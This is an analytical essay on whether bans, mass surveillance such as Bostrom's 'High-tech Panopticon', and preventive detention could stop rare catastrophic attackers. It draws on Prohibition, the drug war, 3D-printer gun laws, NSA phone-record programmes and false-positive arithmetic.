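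Prohibition greatly expanded federal law enforcement. According to the Federal Judicial Center, prosecutors brought an average of 17,269 federal criminal cases a year between 1904 and 1917, and 75,400 a year between 1921 and 1933. Nearly two-thirds of the later cases were Prohibition cases. Congress raised the number of district judgeships from 98 to 143, but this was still far too few, so the courts gave light sentences in exchange for guilty pleas. *Racism Runs Dry* (Garb 2017), a review of the historian Lisa McGirr's book on Prohibition, reports that the average federal prison population tripled between 1920 and 1930 and that spending on law enforcement rose nearly fivefold. The police concentrated on immigrants, Black Americans and poor people, while wealthy people drank in nightclubs.

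In 1930 the government employed 1,450 front-line Prohibition agents, compared with 350 FBI field agents, as the historian Richard Hamm notes in *Enforcing Prohibition with a massive new federal force of poorly trained agents*. Many were political appointees. In six years, 752 Prohibition officials lost their jobs for misconduct or delinquency, mainly drunkenness and bribery. By their own count, the agents killed 89 people. A group campaigning for repeal put deaths from enforcement at about 1,000.

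Despite these figures, enforcement of Prohibition fell far short of the maximum possible. The country had about 123 million people, so there was one front-line federal agent for every 85,000. Local police helped, but some states made little effort. The law also let people keep any alcohol they already had at home. Prohibition is good evidence that a popular product can survive a badly funded ban, but weaker evidence of what a government could achieve if it were willing to search every house.

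### Cocaine and heroin

The later war on drugs is a better test, because the United States spent far more on it and kept it going for decades. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that by about 2007 American governments spent $40 billion a year on drug control, three-quarters of it on enforcement, and held about half a million people in prisons and jails for drug offences.

Tougher enforcement does not always raise prices. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, while the price, adjusted for purity, was only a quarter as high. They suggest several possible reasons for the fall in price, including larger and more efficient smuggling operations and less violence between dealers. The number of chronic cocaine users fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, but Caulkins and Reuter mostly attribute the slow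 decline in demand to users growing older, dying or giving up.

Most of the effect of enforcing a ban probably comes from the first small amount of enforcement. Making a drug illegal keeps its price high because sellers have to hide, work in small quantities and do without courts or machinery. Imprisoning more and more dealers after that seems to add little. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices further, although they warned that the studies were few and had serious problems.

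Small markets may be much easier to suppress. When hardly anyone uses a drug, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, and the police can concentrate on the few people involved. If the market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, each seller's risk falls by half. Caulkins and Reuter suspect that police have kept several drugs from ever becoming popular, but this is hard to prove because nobody can observe the markets that would otherwise have existed.

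Once a mass market exists, shrinking it is extremely difficult. Communist China may be the last country to have clearly done so, when it suppressed its opium market in the 1950s. Caulkins and Reuter say that China used coercion incompatible with even modest civil rights, and they know of no democratic government that has had similar success.

### Fentanyl and the advantage of being small

Bans also change what people sell. Smugglers mainly need to avoid detection, so strong, compact products have an advantage over weak, bulky ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug prohibition, cites figures from the economist Irving Fisher showing that during Prohibition the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent, while the price of spirits rose by only 270 per cent. Bootleggers therefore moved from beer to whiskey. Critics of prohibition call this shift towards stronger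 products the iron law of prohibition.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is the extreme case. It is roughly 50 times as potent as heroin, so a trafficker who switches to it can hide about a fiftieth of the weight for the same number of doses. The US Drug Enforcement Administration considers two milligrams a potentially lethal dose for someone without tolerance, which means a kilogram contains half a million such doses. Fentanyl is also made in laboratories, so there are no poppy fields to find from the air.

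The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 48,000 overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, in 2024, down from more than 70,000 in 2023. The fall is a reason not to assume that nothing can be done about a compact drug. But it is hard to credit to policing alone, since treatment and overdose-reversing medicine have also become more widely available, and fentanyl still reaches enough people to kill tens of thousands a year. The weight of drugs seized is not a good measure of enforcement either. A large haul could mean that police have become better at finding fentanyl or that there is more of it to find, and nobody knows the total well enough to calculate a reliable interception rate.

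A dangerous pathogen would be even harder to find than fentanyl. Traffickers must keep moving fentanyl because users consume it, but a pathogen makes copies of itself, so an attacker might need to hide a single vial only once.

### Printers that refuse to make guns

Drugs differ from easy nukes in that most producers want to sell what they make. Home-made guns are a closer comparison in this respect, because someone can make one for personal use without dealing with an illegal seller. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns and submitted them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and the figures don't show how many of the guns came from 3D printers. But the number of 3D printers in the world has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to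 over 3 million today, and some cost only a few hundred dollars.

About a third of American states already restrict home-made guns. In 2026 New York and California went further by regulating the machines that make them. New York's governor signed its law on 27 May. Once the state has written the rules, sellers will have to equip every 3D printer with software that checks each design against a state library of gun blueprints before printing starts, according to the Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*. The software would block designs that look too similar to gun parts. Fortune (2026) reports that the requirement won't begin until 2029, or later if a panel of experts decides the technology isn't ready.

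The main requirement of California's law, which followed in September, might never take effect because it depends on a private standards organization, ASTM International. If ASTM publishes a standard for the blocking technology, the state's Department of Justice will have two years to issue its own guidance or regulations. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking, as CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) explains.

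This approach is appealing because the state can regulate a small number of manufacturers instead of watching millions of printer owners. It also seems less intrusive than searching homes, since a printer could in principle check a design and block it without reporting the attempt to anyone. Many colour copiers already block the copying of banknotes, and few people think of them as state surveillance.

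Guns, however, are harder to recognize than banknotes. Banknotes carry standard markings that a copier can detect, but software has to identify a gun part by its shape, and many harmless objects have similar shapes. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, raises the possibility that the software will mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. A filter strict enough to catch slightly redesigned guns would also block some harmless parts, such as those used to repair washing machines.

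The larger problem is that the filter would stop determined people only if the state also policed the printers they already own. California's law exempts existing printers, and its supporters at Moms Demand Action, a gun-control group, describe it as focused on future sales to consumers. Someone who wants to print a gun could use an old printer or replace the software on a new one. To prevent this, the state would have to find and register the old machines and stop people from modifying printers they own.

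California's legislators considered the second step. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* describes a May 2026 version of the bill that would have made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that this would effectively criminalize independently written open-source printer software. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyses a June version that would also have limited sales to models on a state list. The official summary of the final law contains neither provision.

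A ban on one object can turn into monitoring of a general-purpose tool. Under New York's plan, a new printer would check every toy and spare part its owner designed. How intrusive the monitoring becomes depends mostly on how many failures the state will accept. A filter that stops casual gun-makers might reduce shootings even if experts can defeat it. If printers could make a weapon that destroys cities, the same filter would be nearly useless, and legislators would face strong pressure to restore the provisions they dropped in California and add much worse ones. They would also face a constitutional dispute. The Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* notes that courts have yet to settle whether a digital blueprint is closer to protected speech or to a gun component.

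### Which lessons carry over?

The biggest difference between these bans and a ban on mass destruction is demand. Millions of people want alcohol or drugs, while hardly anyone wants to destroy civilization. When a drug dealer is arrested, someone else can step in to supply his customers, but arresting someone who wants to release a pathogen doesn't encourage anyone else to try. A ban on mass destruction would also probably not lead to hundreds of thousands of court cases, or give criminals enough customers to fund bribery on the scale of Prohibition. Friends and relatives would be much more willing to report a violator. If attackers had to buy what they need from illegal dealers, the market would be small, and small illegal markets seem to be the easiest kind to suppress.

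These advantages shrink if the dangerous thing is also useful. Far more people want a 3D printer than a home-made gun. If the state could prevent an attack only by banning a popular machine, it would again face mass demand and replacement sellers, even though almost none of the buyers meant any harm.

Enforcement that raises prices, as a tax does, could stop some members of the apocalyptic residual whom the threat of prison doesn't deter, provided that they need to buy something expensive. They resemble buyers who want something at any price, but their budgets are still limited. Someone willing to pay $1 million for a weapon can't do so with savings of $20,000. Higher prices wouldn't stop anyone from making the weapon Bostrom imagines, made from a battery and a piece of metal.

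A ban on the worst pathogens has much less room for failure. Miron and Zwiebel estimate that Prohibition cut drinking by about 70 per cent at its most effective. Even with only 83 would-be attackers, a ban on the worst pathogens could tolerate just one miss in 790. The two figures measure different things, because the fall in drinking includes people who chose to obey the law. But this makes the comparison look worse for the police, since a ban on mass destruction can't count on would-be attackers to obey.

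Having so few violators would make up for this only if the police knew who they were. Suppose governments spent $30 billion a year, about what the United States was spending on drug enforcement around 2007, on the 8,300 people in Bostrom's one-in-a-million estimate. That would be $3.6 million per person, enough to have a team follow each of them around the clock. If the police had no idea who these people were, they would have to spread the money over all 8.3 billion people in the world, which comes to $3.60 each.

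Prohibition also gives a reason to worry about police powers even if violations are rare. Mass disobedience crowded the courts and prisons, but some of the new search powers had a different cause. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed agents to search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause to believe it contained alcohol. As the Federal Judicial Center explains, the car would be gone by the time the agents could get a warrant. That reasoning depends on how quickly someone can move or hide the evidence, so it would apply even if only one car in the country carried alcohol. The police still use the rule, more than 90 years after Prohibition ended.

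## Can monitoring pick out the few who matter?

Police who don't know which 8,300 people to follow could watch everybody and hope to spot the dangerous few. Bostrom sketches a system for doing this with technology only slightly more advanced than what people already carry. The world could probably afford it, but the harder problem is that nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent.

### A camera around every neck

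In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software relays the feed to a monitoring station, a vast office complex that operates day and night. There a "freedom officer" watches and listens to the feed and decides what to do. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit.

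In Bostrom's vignette, people may take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

In a note, Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymized video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten of them voted to investigate. This would work well if the citizens rarely made mistakes. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly voting to investigate, about 3 per cent of innocent people's videos would reach the authorities, but if that chance were 10 per cent, about 55 per cent of those videos would.

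Bostrom doesn't discuss broken tags, but they would matter in a system that has to be nearly perfect. If one tag in a thousand failed on a given day, 8.3 million video feeds would stop. Officers would have no video to check, so someone would have to find out whether each wearer's battery had run out or the wearer had disabled the tag to hide something.

### What would it cost?

Bostrom supposes that the cost of the Panopticon might fall to around $140 per person per year, or $1.16 trillion for 8.3 billion people. In April, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projected this year's world output at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The Panopticon would therefore cost 0.92 per cent of world output by the first measure and 0.52 per cent by the second. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global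 Economy* (2026) gives a newer IMF forecast of slightly over $128 trillion at market rates, which hardly changes the result.

Bostrom wrote that $140 per person would be less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When the paper came out in 2019, that was true only at purchasing-power parity. At market exchange rates, the share was about 1.2 per cent, based on about 7.7 billion people and world output of $88.5 trillion. Growth and inflation have since made his claim true by both measures.

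The $140 is itself an assumption, and it would be hard to achieve. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, it comes to about 1.6 cents per person per hour, which would have to cover the tag, network, storage, computing and staff. The cost would also weigh much more heavily on poor countries. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, it would be 14 per cent of output. Richer countries would probably have to pay, since one unmonitored country could be enough for an attacker.

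Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would probably save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But a government with a narrow mandate couldn't collect most of these savings, because its officers would have to ignore the burglaries they saw. So the savings would be a constant temptation to broaden the mandate.

### Which preparations could a camera catch?

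Bostrom expects that a state making full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable share of possible Type-1 vulnerabilities. Whether it could deal with a particular one would again depend on how slow, visible and distinctive the preparations were.

Detecting an attempt helps stop it only if the police arrive in time. Suppose someone needs 20 minutes to finish a weapon after first doing something suspicious. If the software takes one minute to raise an alarm, an officer takes five to review it and the police take another 15 to arrive, they will be a minute too late.

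The two dangers raised most often in this debate are hard to catch for opposite reasons. A camera could clearly record someone assembling Bostrom's easy nuke, and few people would put those parts together for any other purpose, but the job might take only a few minutes. Making a pathogen would probably take much longer, but a camera would show only someone moving clear liquids between tubes. It wouldn't show what the tubes contain, so the work would look the same as a student's harmless experiment.

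A state could make the second case easier by banning the harmless activity too. If nobody could lawfully do biology at home, software would only need to recognize laboratory equipment in a kitchen. Detection would be more reliable, but the list of prohibitions would grow. The list also grows when a ban on printed guns leads to rules about printers.

### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

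Suppose the software flags 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If there are 8,300 plotters among 8.3 billion people, it flags about 8,200 of them and misses 83. It also flags 8.3 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter.

These innocent people are false positives. There are so many of them because the base rate, the share of plotters in the population, is so low. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged person is a plotter:

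odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

= 1/1,000,000 × (0.99 ÷ 0.001)

≈ 1/1,000

A flag is very strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by 990. But those odds start at one in a million, so they rise to only about one in a thousand. If the world had only 83 plotters, the software would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter.

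Bostrom expects that after attacks had destroyed a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The software in this example flags ten times too many innocent people to meet even that standard. To reach that ratio, it could flag only about one innocent person in 10,000, which would still be around 820,000 people.

Checking the flagged people again would help a great deal if the second check were independent of the first. The table shows what would happen if the state used two checks, each as accurate as the one above. The last row shows a single check with a far lower false-positive rate.

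| Rule for raising an alarm | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check is positive | 83 | 8.3 million | 1,000 |
| Both checks are positive | 165 | 8,300 | 1 |
| Either check is positive | About 1 | 16.6 million | 2,000 |
| One better check is positive (false-positive rate of one in a million) | 83 | 8,300 | 1 |

Requiring positive results on both tests nearly solves the problem of false positives, but it doubles the number of missed plotters. Accepting a positive result on either test reduces misses but increases false positives. If civilization could survive 100 successful attacks, it could tolerate the 83 misses from a single test but not the 165 from requiring two positives. If a single successful attack were fatal, even accepting either result would be inadequate, because it would leave only a 44 per cent chance of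 catching every plotter.

Real checks would also make some of the same mistakes. If the software flags a hobby chemist because of the glassware on the table, an officer watching the video will see the same glassware. Suppose the second check wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the innocent people the first one flagged, instead of 0.1 per cent. That leaves 830,000 innocent people still flagged, or about 100 per plotter. A second check is most useful when it uses new information, such as the person's purchase records or a conversation with them.

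The Panopticon would also have to repeat its checks constantly. If the false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent applied to each day, and a person's chance of a false alarm were the same every day, about 31 per cent of innocent people, or around 2.5 billion, would trigger at least one alarm a year.

Even so, people could review this many alarms. If each review took ten minutes, 8.3 million alarms a day would take about 173,000 eight-hour shifts. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the system might need 275,000 reviewers. At $50,000 each, they would cost slightly more than 1 per cent of the Panopticon's budget. The harm from false positives would depend mainly on what happened to people after they were flagged, since a ten-minute look at a video is a small intrusion compared with an armed raid.

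### Phone records

The United States has tried something similar on a smaller scale. In late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting telephone records in bulk, and its orders eventually covered nearly all the records of certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA kept them for five years.

Before analysts could search the records, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that a particular number was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then use that number as a "seed" and retrieve the records of numbers up to three "hops" away, meaning the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. David Medine, who chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, told Congress in *Statement of David Medine*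 (2014) that a court had approved a change in 2012. Searches from every seed could then run automatically, with the results going into a repository called the "corporate store".

If everyone has 75 contacts and none of these overlap, three hops from a single seed reach about 428,000 phone numbers. The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012, which on the same assumptions would reach 128 million. Real contacts overlap, so the true figure would have been lower, but a search that starts with a few hundred suspects can still take in a large part of a country.

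PCLOB (2014) reviewed the programme with access to classified material and could not find "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. It also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

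The records did provide extra leads about known suspects, although these mostly duplicated what the FBI was finding for itself. They also helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection, so investigators could work on something else. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014) that two of the board's five members disagreed with some of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations.

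In 2015, Congress replaced the programme with one that collected records connected to particular targets. The NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to a second review by PCLOB, though these totals include duplicates and marketing calls. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, published by POGO, a group that investigates government abuses, traces them to 11 new targets that year and perhaps 40 from the year before. Even if all 51 contributed, that is more than 370,000 numbers per target, although robocalls probably inflate the figure.

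This programme led to 15 intelligence reports in about four years. The FBI told PCLOB that only two of them gave it new information. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program* (Setzer, 2020) says that the FBI vetted someone because of one of these reports and decided to take no further action. The other contained new information about a phone number the authorities already knew, and it led to the programme's only significant investigation.

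This is good evidence that the NSA could collect an enormous number of phone records and learn very little that ordinary investigators didn't know, but it is weaker evidence about the Panopticon. Phone records show relationships, so they are most useful for tracing a network, and a lone attacker may not call anyone, whereas a freedom tag would record what the attacker was building. There may also have been few plots for even an excellent programme to find. PCLOB attributed part of the later programme's poor results to changes in technology, so a source of information that is useful now may not stay useful.

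### Looking for a pattern

The NSA started from people it already suspected. The Panopticon would have to recognize strangers by their behaviour, which is much harder. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, criticized attempts to do this. Companies can predict which customers will answer an advertisement because they have records of huge numbers of earlier customers. Terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another, so there is no reliable pattern to learn. Mistakes also do more harm, because a government may investigate an innocent person where a company would only have wasted a letter.

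Jonas and Harper recommended following up on known suspects instead. By late August 2001, the US government had put two of the future September 11 hijackers on a watch list. Investigators looking for them could have linked them to some of the others through details such as shared addresses and phone numbers. This is a good argument for ordinary detective work against organized groups, but it is less reassuring about Bostrom's curious loner, who may have no connection to anyone on a list.

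Police have tried to predict violence in a setting where it is much more common. In 2013 Chicago's police department piloted a list of 426 people whom a computer model had rated as especially likely to be involved in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police had apparently used the list more to find suspects than to prevent violence.

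Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. The department abandoned the project in 2019, and the city's inspector general afterwards reported that the scores had been unreliable. When the pilot began, Chicago had about 2.7 million residents and roughly 2,000 shooting victims a year. The police struggled to make useful predictions even though victims were about 700 times as common as Bostrom's one plotter in a million and there were thousands of past shootings to learn from.

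Chicago's model is an imperfect comparison for the Panopticon because it tried to predict who would later be involved in violence, mostly from police records, while a tag could record someone who had already started building a weapon. Recognizing an act in progress should be easier than predicting one, provided that the act looks distinctive.

### What changes when machines do the watching?

All these programmes began before AI could interpret ordinary speech and video well. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the difficulty of analyzing what was collected used to be the main limit on mass surveillance. Ball worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA. The NSA wanted to "collect it all", but could not analyze so much data in real time. The success it could show Congress was catching someone who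 had given $8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group. London has cameras everywhere, but nobody to watch most of what they record.

Ball thinks AI has removed this limit, so policy and budgets now determine how much a state watches. He imagines US federal agents preparing for protests in an American city. They identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts by comparing the accounts with data they have bought legally. AI-run accounts join private chat groups and collect plans. Cameras recognize particular people when they cross a police line. Ball says all the technology in this hypothetical scenario is already in widespread use.

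In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six deployed systems, including Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive policing system. They conclude that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, and that human oversight often fails because the people using a system don't follow the rules. This is a problem for Bostrom's freedom officers, who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. An officer who has seen a thousand false alarms in a row may check the next one less carefully.

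US law may also be lagging behind surveillance technology. Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026) argue in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock, which promised to read licence plates, has built a system that can track dissenters.

These systems show that surveillance has become much cheaper, but they are poor evidence that a state could find one plotter in a million. Protesters are far more common than plotters. Suppose 1 per cent of a city's million residents join a protest, and software recognizes them with the same accuracy as in the earlier example. It flags 9,900 protesters and 990 other people, so ten flags are right for every one that is wrong. When the police are looking for Bostrom's plotters, the same accuracy produces a thousand wrong flags for every right one. A surveillance system could therefore be very useful to a government against its critics long before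 it was good at preventing a catastrophe.

AI could still improve the odds of finding plotters. It could examine every alarm more closely than a tired officer would, and combine the video with other records. A system that understands chemistry might also recognize a dangerous procedure that nobody had attempted before, which weakens Jonas and Harper's objection about the lack of past examples.

Proving that monitoring worked would be difficult, because misses are much harder to measure than false positives, which would be plentiful and easy to count. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misses fewer than one attempt in 79,000, the standard for a weapon that is fatal after one success, testers would need to stage about 237,000 attempts and catch every one. The staged attempts would also have to resemble those of real attackers, who would try to do something the testers hadn't thought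 of.

### Setting the threshold

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that better technology cannot remove the need to choose between two kinds of error. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone risky. A low threshold catches more real threats but also flags more innocent people, who may then turn against the government. A high threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more threats. The problem is especially bad when real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials have reasons to manipulate the statistics.

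Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China, where strong incentives to prevent unrest push local officials to be too strict. Citizens respond by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. When strictness causes a backlash, the central government steps in and relaxes the rules, a cycle the two researchers call "threshold whiplash". They point to the end of the country's "zero Covid" policy. After nearly three years of lockdowns and other controls, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and the government announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December.

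The lockdowns show that even an authoritarian government may be unable to sustain a very strict policy, but they differ from a system that picks out individuals. They restricted whole cities at once, so the mass protests are not surprising. A more accurate classifier would also make the choice of threshold less painful. Someone would still have to set one, but a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would flag 8.3 million innocent people, while a rate of one in a million would flag 8,300.

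Whiplash would still be more dangerous for the Panopticon than for an ordinary autocrat. A government that loosens its controls for a few months can usually survive the dissidents it misses. If a single pathogen could kill billions, the threshold would have to stay low permanently, through years of false alarms when the public might never see an attack.

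## What force is needed once a violation is detected?

Detecting a violation prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. The force needed depends mostly on how much time the police have, which could be months for one weapon and minutes for another. If a government refuses to enforce the ban, other states also have to decide whether to use force against it, as they did with Iraq and Iran.

### A time budget

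Stopping an attempt takes five steps. Software or a witness raises an alarm, someone verifies it, someone with authority decides what to do, officers travel to the place, and they stop the act. They succeed only if

alarm + verification + decision + arrival + stopping < lead time

where the lead time runs from the first visible sign to the harm. An attacker may plan for years, but if nothing shows until the last five minutes, the lead time is five minutes.

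The average response has to be much shorter than the lead time, because some responses take longer than others. Suppose the lead time is 60 minutes and the five steps take 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If response times follow a bell curve, about one attempt in 740 will succeed before the police can stop it. That rate would be excellent for burglary, but if 8,300 people each try once and a single success is fatal, the police can miss only one attempt in 79,000. With the same spread, they would have to cut the average response to about 18 minutes. The average would probably have to be even shorter, because storms and power cuts cause more long delays than a bell curve predicts.

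Steps can also fail outright. If each of the five works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chain works only 95 per cent of the time. For the chain to fail only once in 79,000 attempts, each step could fail only about once in 395,000.

### Six months or three hours

A group might need six months to build a weapon, using unusual equipment that is visible from the start, while one person might assemble a weapon from ordinary parts in three hours and do nothing suspicious beforehand. The times in the table are invented, but they show how differently the police could work in the two cases.

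| Step | Six months of lead time | Three hours of lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 week | 1 minute |
| Verification | 6 weeks | 10 minutes |
| Decision | 2 weeks | 4 minutes |
| Arrival | 1 week | 30 minutes |
| Stopping the act | 1 day | 15 minutes |
| Total | About 10 weeks | 1 hour |
| Time to spare | About 16 weeks | 2 hours |

If the police have six months to act, ordinary law enforcement could be enough. Detectives can check purchases and question suppliers, a judge can study the evidence before issuing a warrant, and a specialist team can travel from the capital. A country might need only one or two such teams. Nobody has to act without orders, and if the first search finds nothing, there is time for another.

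Three hours also looks like more than enough time, because the table assumes that officers are never more than half an hour away. Travelling in a straight line at 60 kilometres an hour, they could reach anywhere within 30 kilometres of their station in that time. The world has roughly 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, so covering all of it would take about 58,000 stations. If each station keeps six officers ready at all times, and filling one post around the clock takes five people, the force would need 1.7 million officers. Halving the arrival time would leave each station covering a quarter of the area, so the number of stations would quadruple and the force would grow to almost 7 million. Vehicles three times as fast would cut the number of stations to a ninth.

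These figures are minimums, because roads bend and cities would need extra teams to handle false alarms. They are still not absurd, since the world's police forces already employ several times 1.7 million people.

Having only four minutes to decide would change policing more. A judge on call could read a summary in that time, but would have little evidence except the monitoring station's own account. In practice, the officer on duty would probably decide, following standing orders about when to break down a door. That would give a lot of power to someone junior, who would also know that waiting wrongly could destroy a city.

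When the lead time is even shorter, the delay from human review becomes a problem. In the earlier example of a weapon that takes 20 minutes to finish, the police arrive one minute late because an officer spends five minutes checking the alarm. The simplest way to save time is to skip the check and send the police as soon as the software raises an alarm. They would then arrive four minutes before the weapon is finished, but they would also go to the homes of many more innocent people. If a weapon took only three minutes, no police force could get there in time, and only a machine already in the room, acting automatically, could intervene.

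Bostrom's Panopticon is gentler than this, since the police arrest only the small fraction of people who ignore repeated warnings. That seems a good way to deal with careless or curious people. But someone determined to destroy a city might respond to the first warning by hurrying, so warning people first is safe only when there is time to spare.

### Why act on suspicion?

Waiting usually improves the evidence but leaves less time to stop the violation. The need for near-perfect reliability also pushes police to act on weaker evidence, because any suspect they leave alone could be the one who goes on to commit the violation.

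A simple calculation shows how strong the pressure could become. Let p be the probability that a suspect will carry out an attack, H the harm the attack would do, and C the harm of locking up an innocent person. Compared with doing nothing, detention reduces expected harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + H)

Suppose that wrongly locking someone up for life is as bad as one death, and that the attack would kill a million people. The threshold is then about one in a million. But Bostrom thinks one in a million people in the whole population may be beyond deterrence, so the rule comes close to justifying the state locking up everybody.

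The rule goes wrong because it compares detention only with doing nothing. Searching someone's home does much less harm than imprisoning them for life, and it might show whether the suspicion is correct. Still, officials who had no time for a search would face something like the formula's choice between detention and doing nothing, and would have a strong reason to act on very weak evidence.

Bostrom mentions a much higher threshold. He suggests that frightened states might adopt "preemptive incarceration" for anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He describes this as an extreme measure and doesn't recommend it.

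If every detainee had exactly a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter, there would be 99 innocent detainees for each plotter. To catch all 8,300 plotters in the running example, the state would have to imprison 821,700 innocent people. Most detainees would be somewhat above the 1 per cent threshold, so the real ratio should be better. At an average probability of 5 per cent, there would be 19 innocent people for each plotter.

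This assumes that the probabilities are right. If people who appear to have a 1 per cent chance of being plotters really have a 0.1 per cent chance, the state will lock up 999 innocent people for each plotter. It will also have trouble discovering the mistake, because neither group will carry out attacks while in prison.

### Is it fair to detain people for what they might do?

Defenders of preventive detention often compare it to quarantine. As the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman pointed out in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979), a state may confine people who carry a deadly disease even though they have done nothing wrong. If that is acceptable, confining people who are dangerous for other reasons may be too, provided the predictions of danger are good enough.

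The usual reply is that a virus spreads whatever its carrier decides, whereas a suspect can still choose not to attack. Locking someone up for a choice they haven't made treats them as a hazard rather than a person. I find this persuasive for ordinary crimes, where the state can reasonably wait until someone commits a crime and then punish them. It is much less persuasive if waiting could lead to a million deaths, but even then it is a reason to treat detainees well, since nearly all of them would have chosen not to attack.

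The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick was otherwise very suspicious of state power, but he argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a community could forbid some people to do risky things that might never hurt anyone. He thought it owed them compensation for the disadvantage. For example, a community that bans someone with epilepsy from driving should help pay for other transport. He applied the same principle to people whom the state restrains because they seem likely to commit crimes.

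The state could afford the compensation in the 1 per cent case. It would have to pay everyone it detained, because it couldn't tell who the plotters were. At $100,000 each, 830,000 detainees would cost $83 billion a year, about 7 per cent of the Panopticon's budget. If the true probability were 0.1 per cent, the bill would rise to $830 billion. The principle would give the state a good financial reason to improve its predictions and release people quickly. It's doubtful, though, that $100,000 a year would make up for losing one's freedom indefinitely.

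Courts have accepted preventive detention only within limits. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that lets judges jail dangerous defendants before trial. Prosecutors must first charge the person with a serious crime and prove the danger at a hearing by clear and convincing evidence, which requires far more than a 1 per cent suspicion.

After the September 11 attacks, Britain went further and allowed indefinite detention without trial for foreign terrorism suspects it couldn't deport. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that this breached human rights law. The judges thought it disproportionate and discriminatory, partly because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. The ruling wouldn't necessarily protect suspects in a world of easy nukes, because whether a measure is proportionate depends on the size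 of the threat, and the judges were considering ordinary bombs.

### Making preparation a crime

A state can avoid some of these objections by punishing what people do to prepare for an attack. Section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism with the intention of committing one or helping someone else commit one. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Such laws threaten would-be attackers with punishment and also let the police arrest them earlier, so the police can use more of the lead time.

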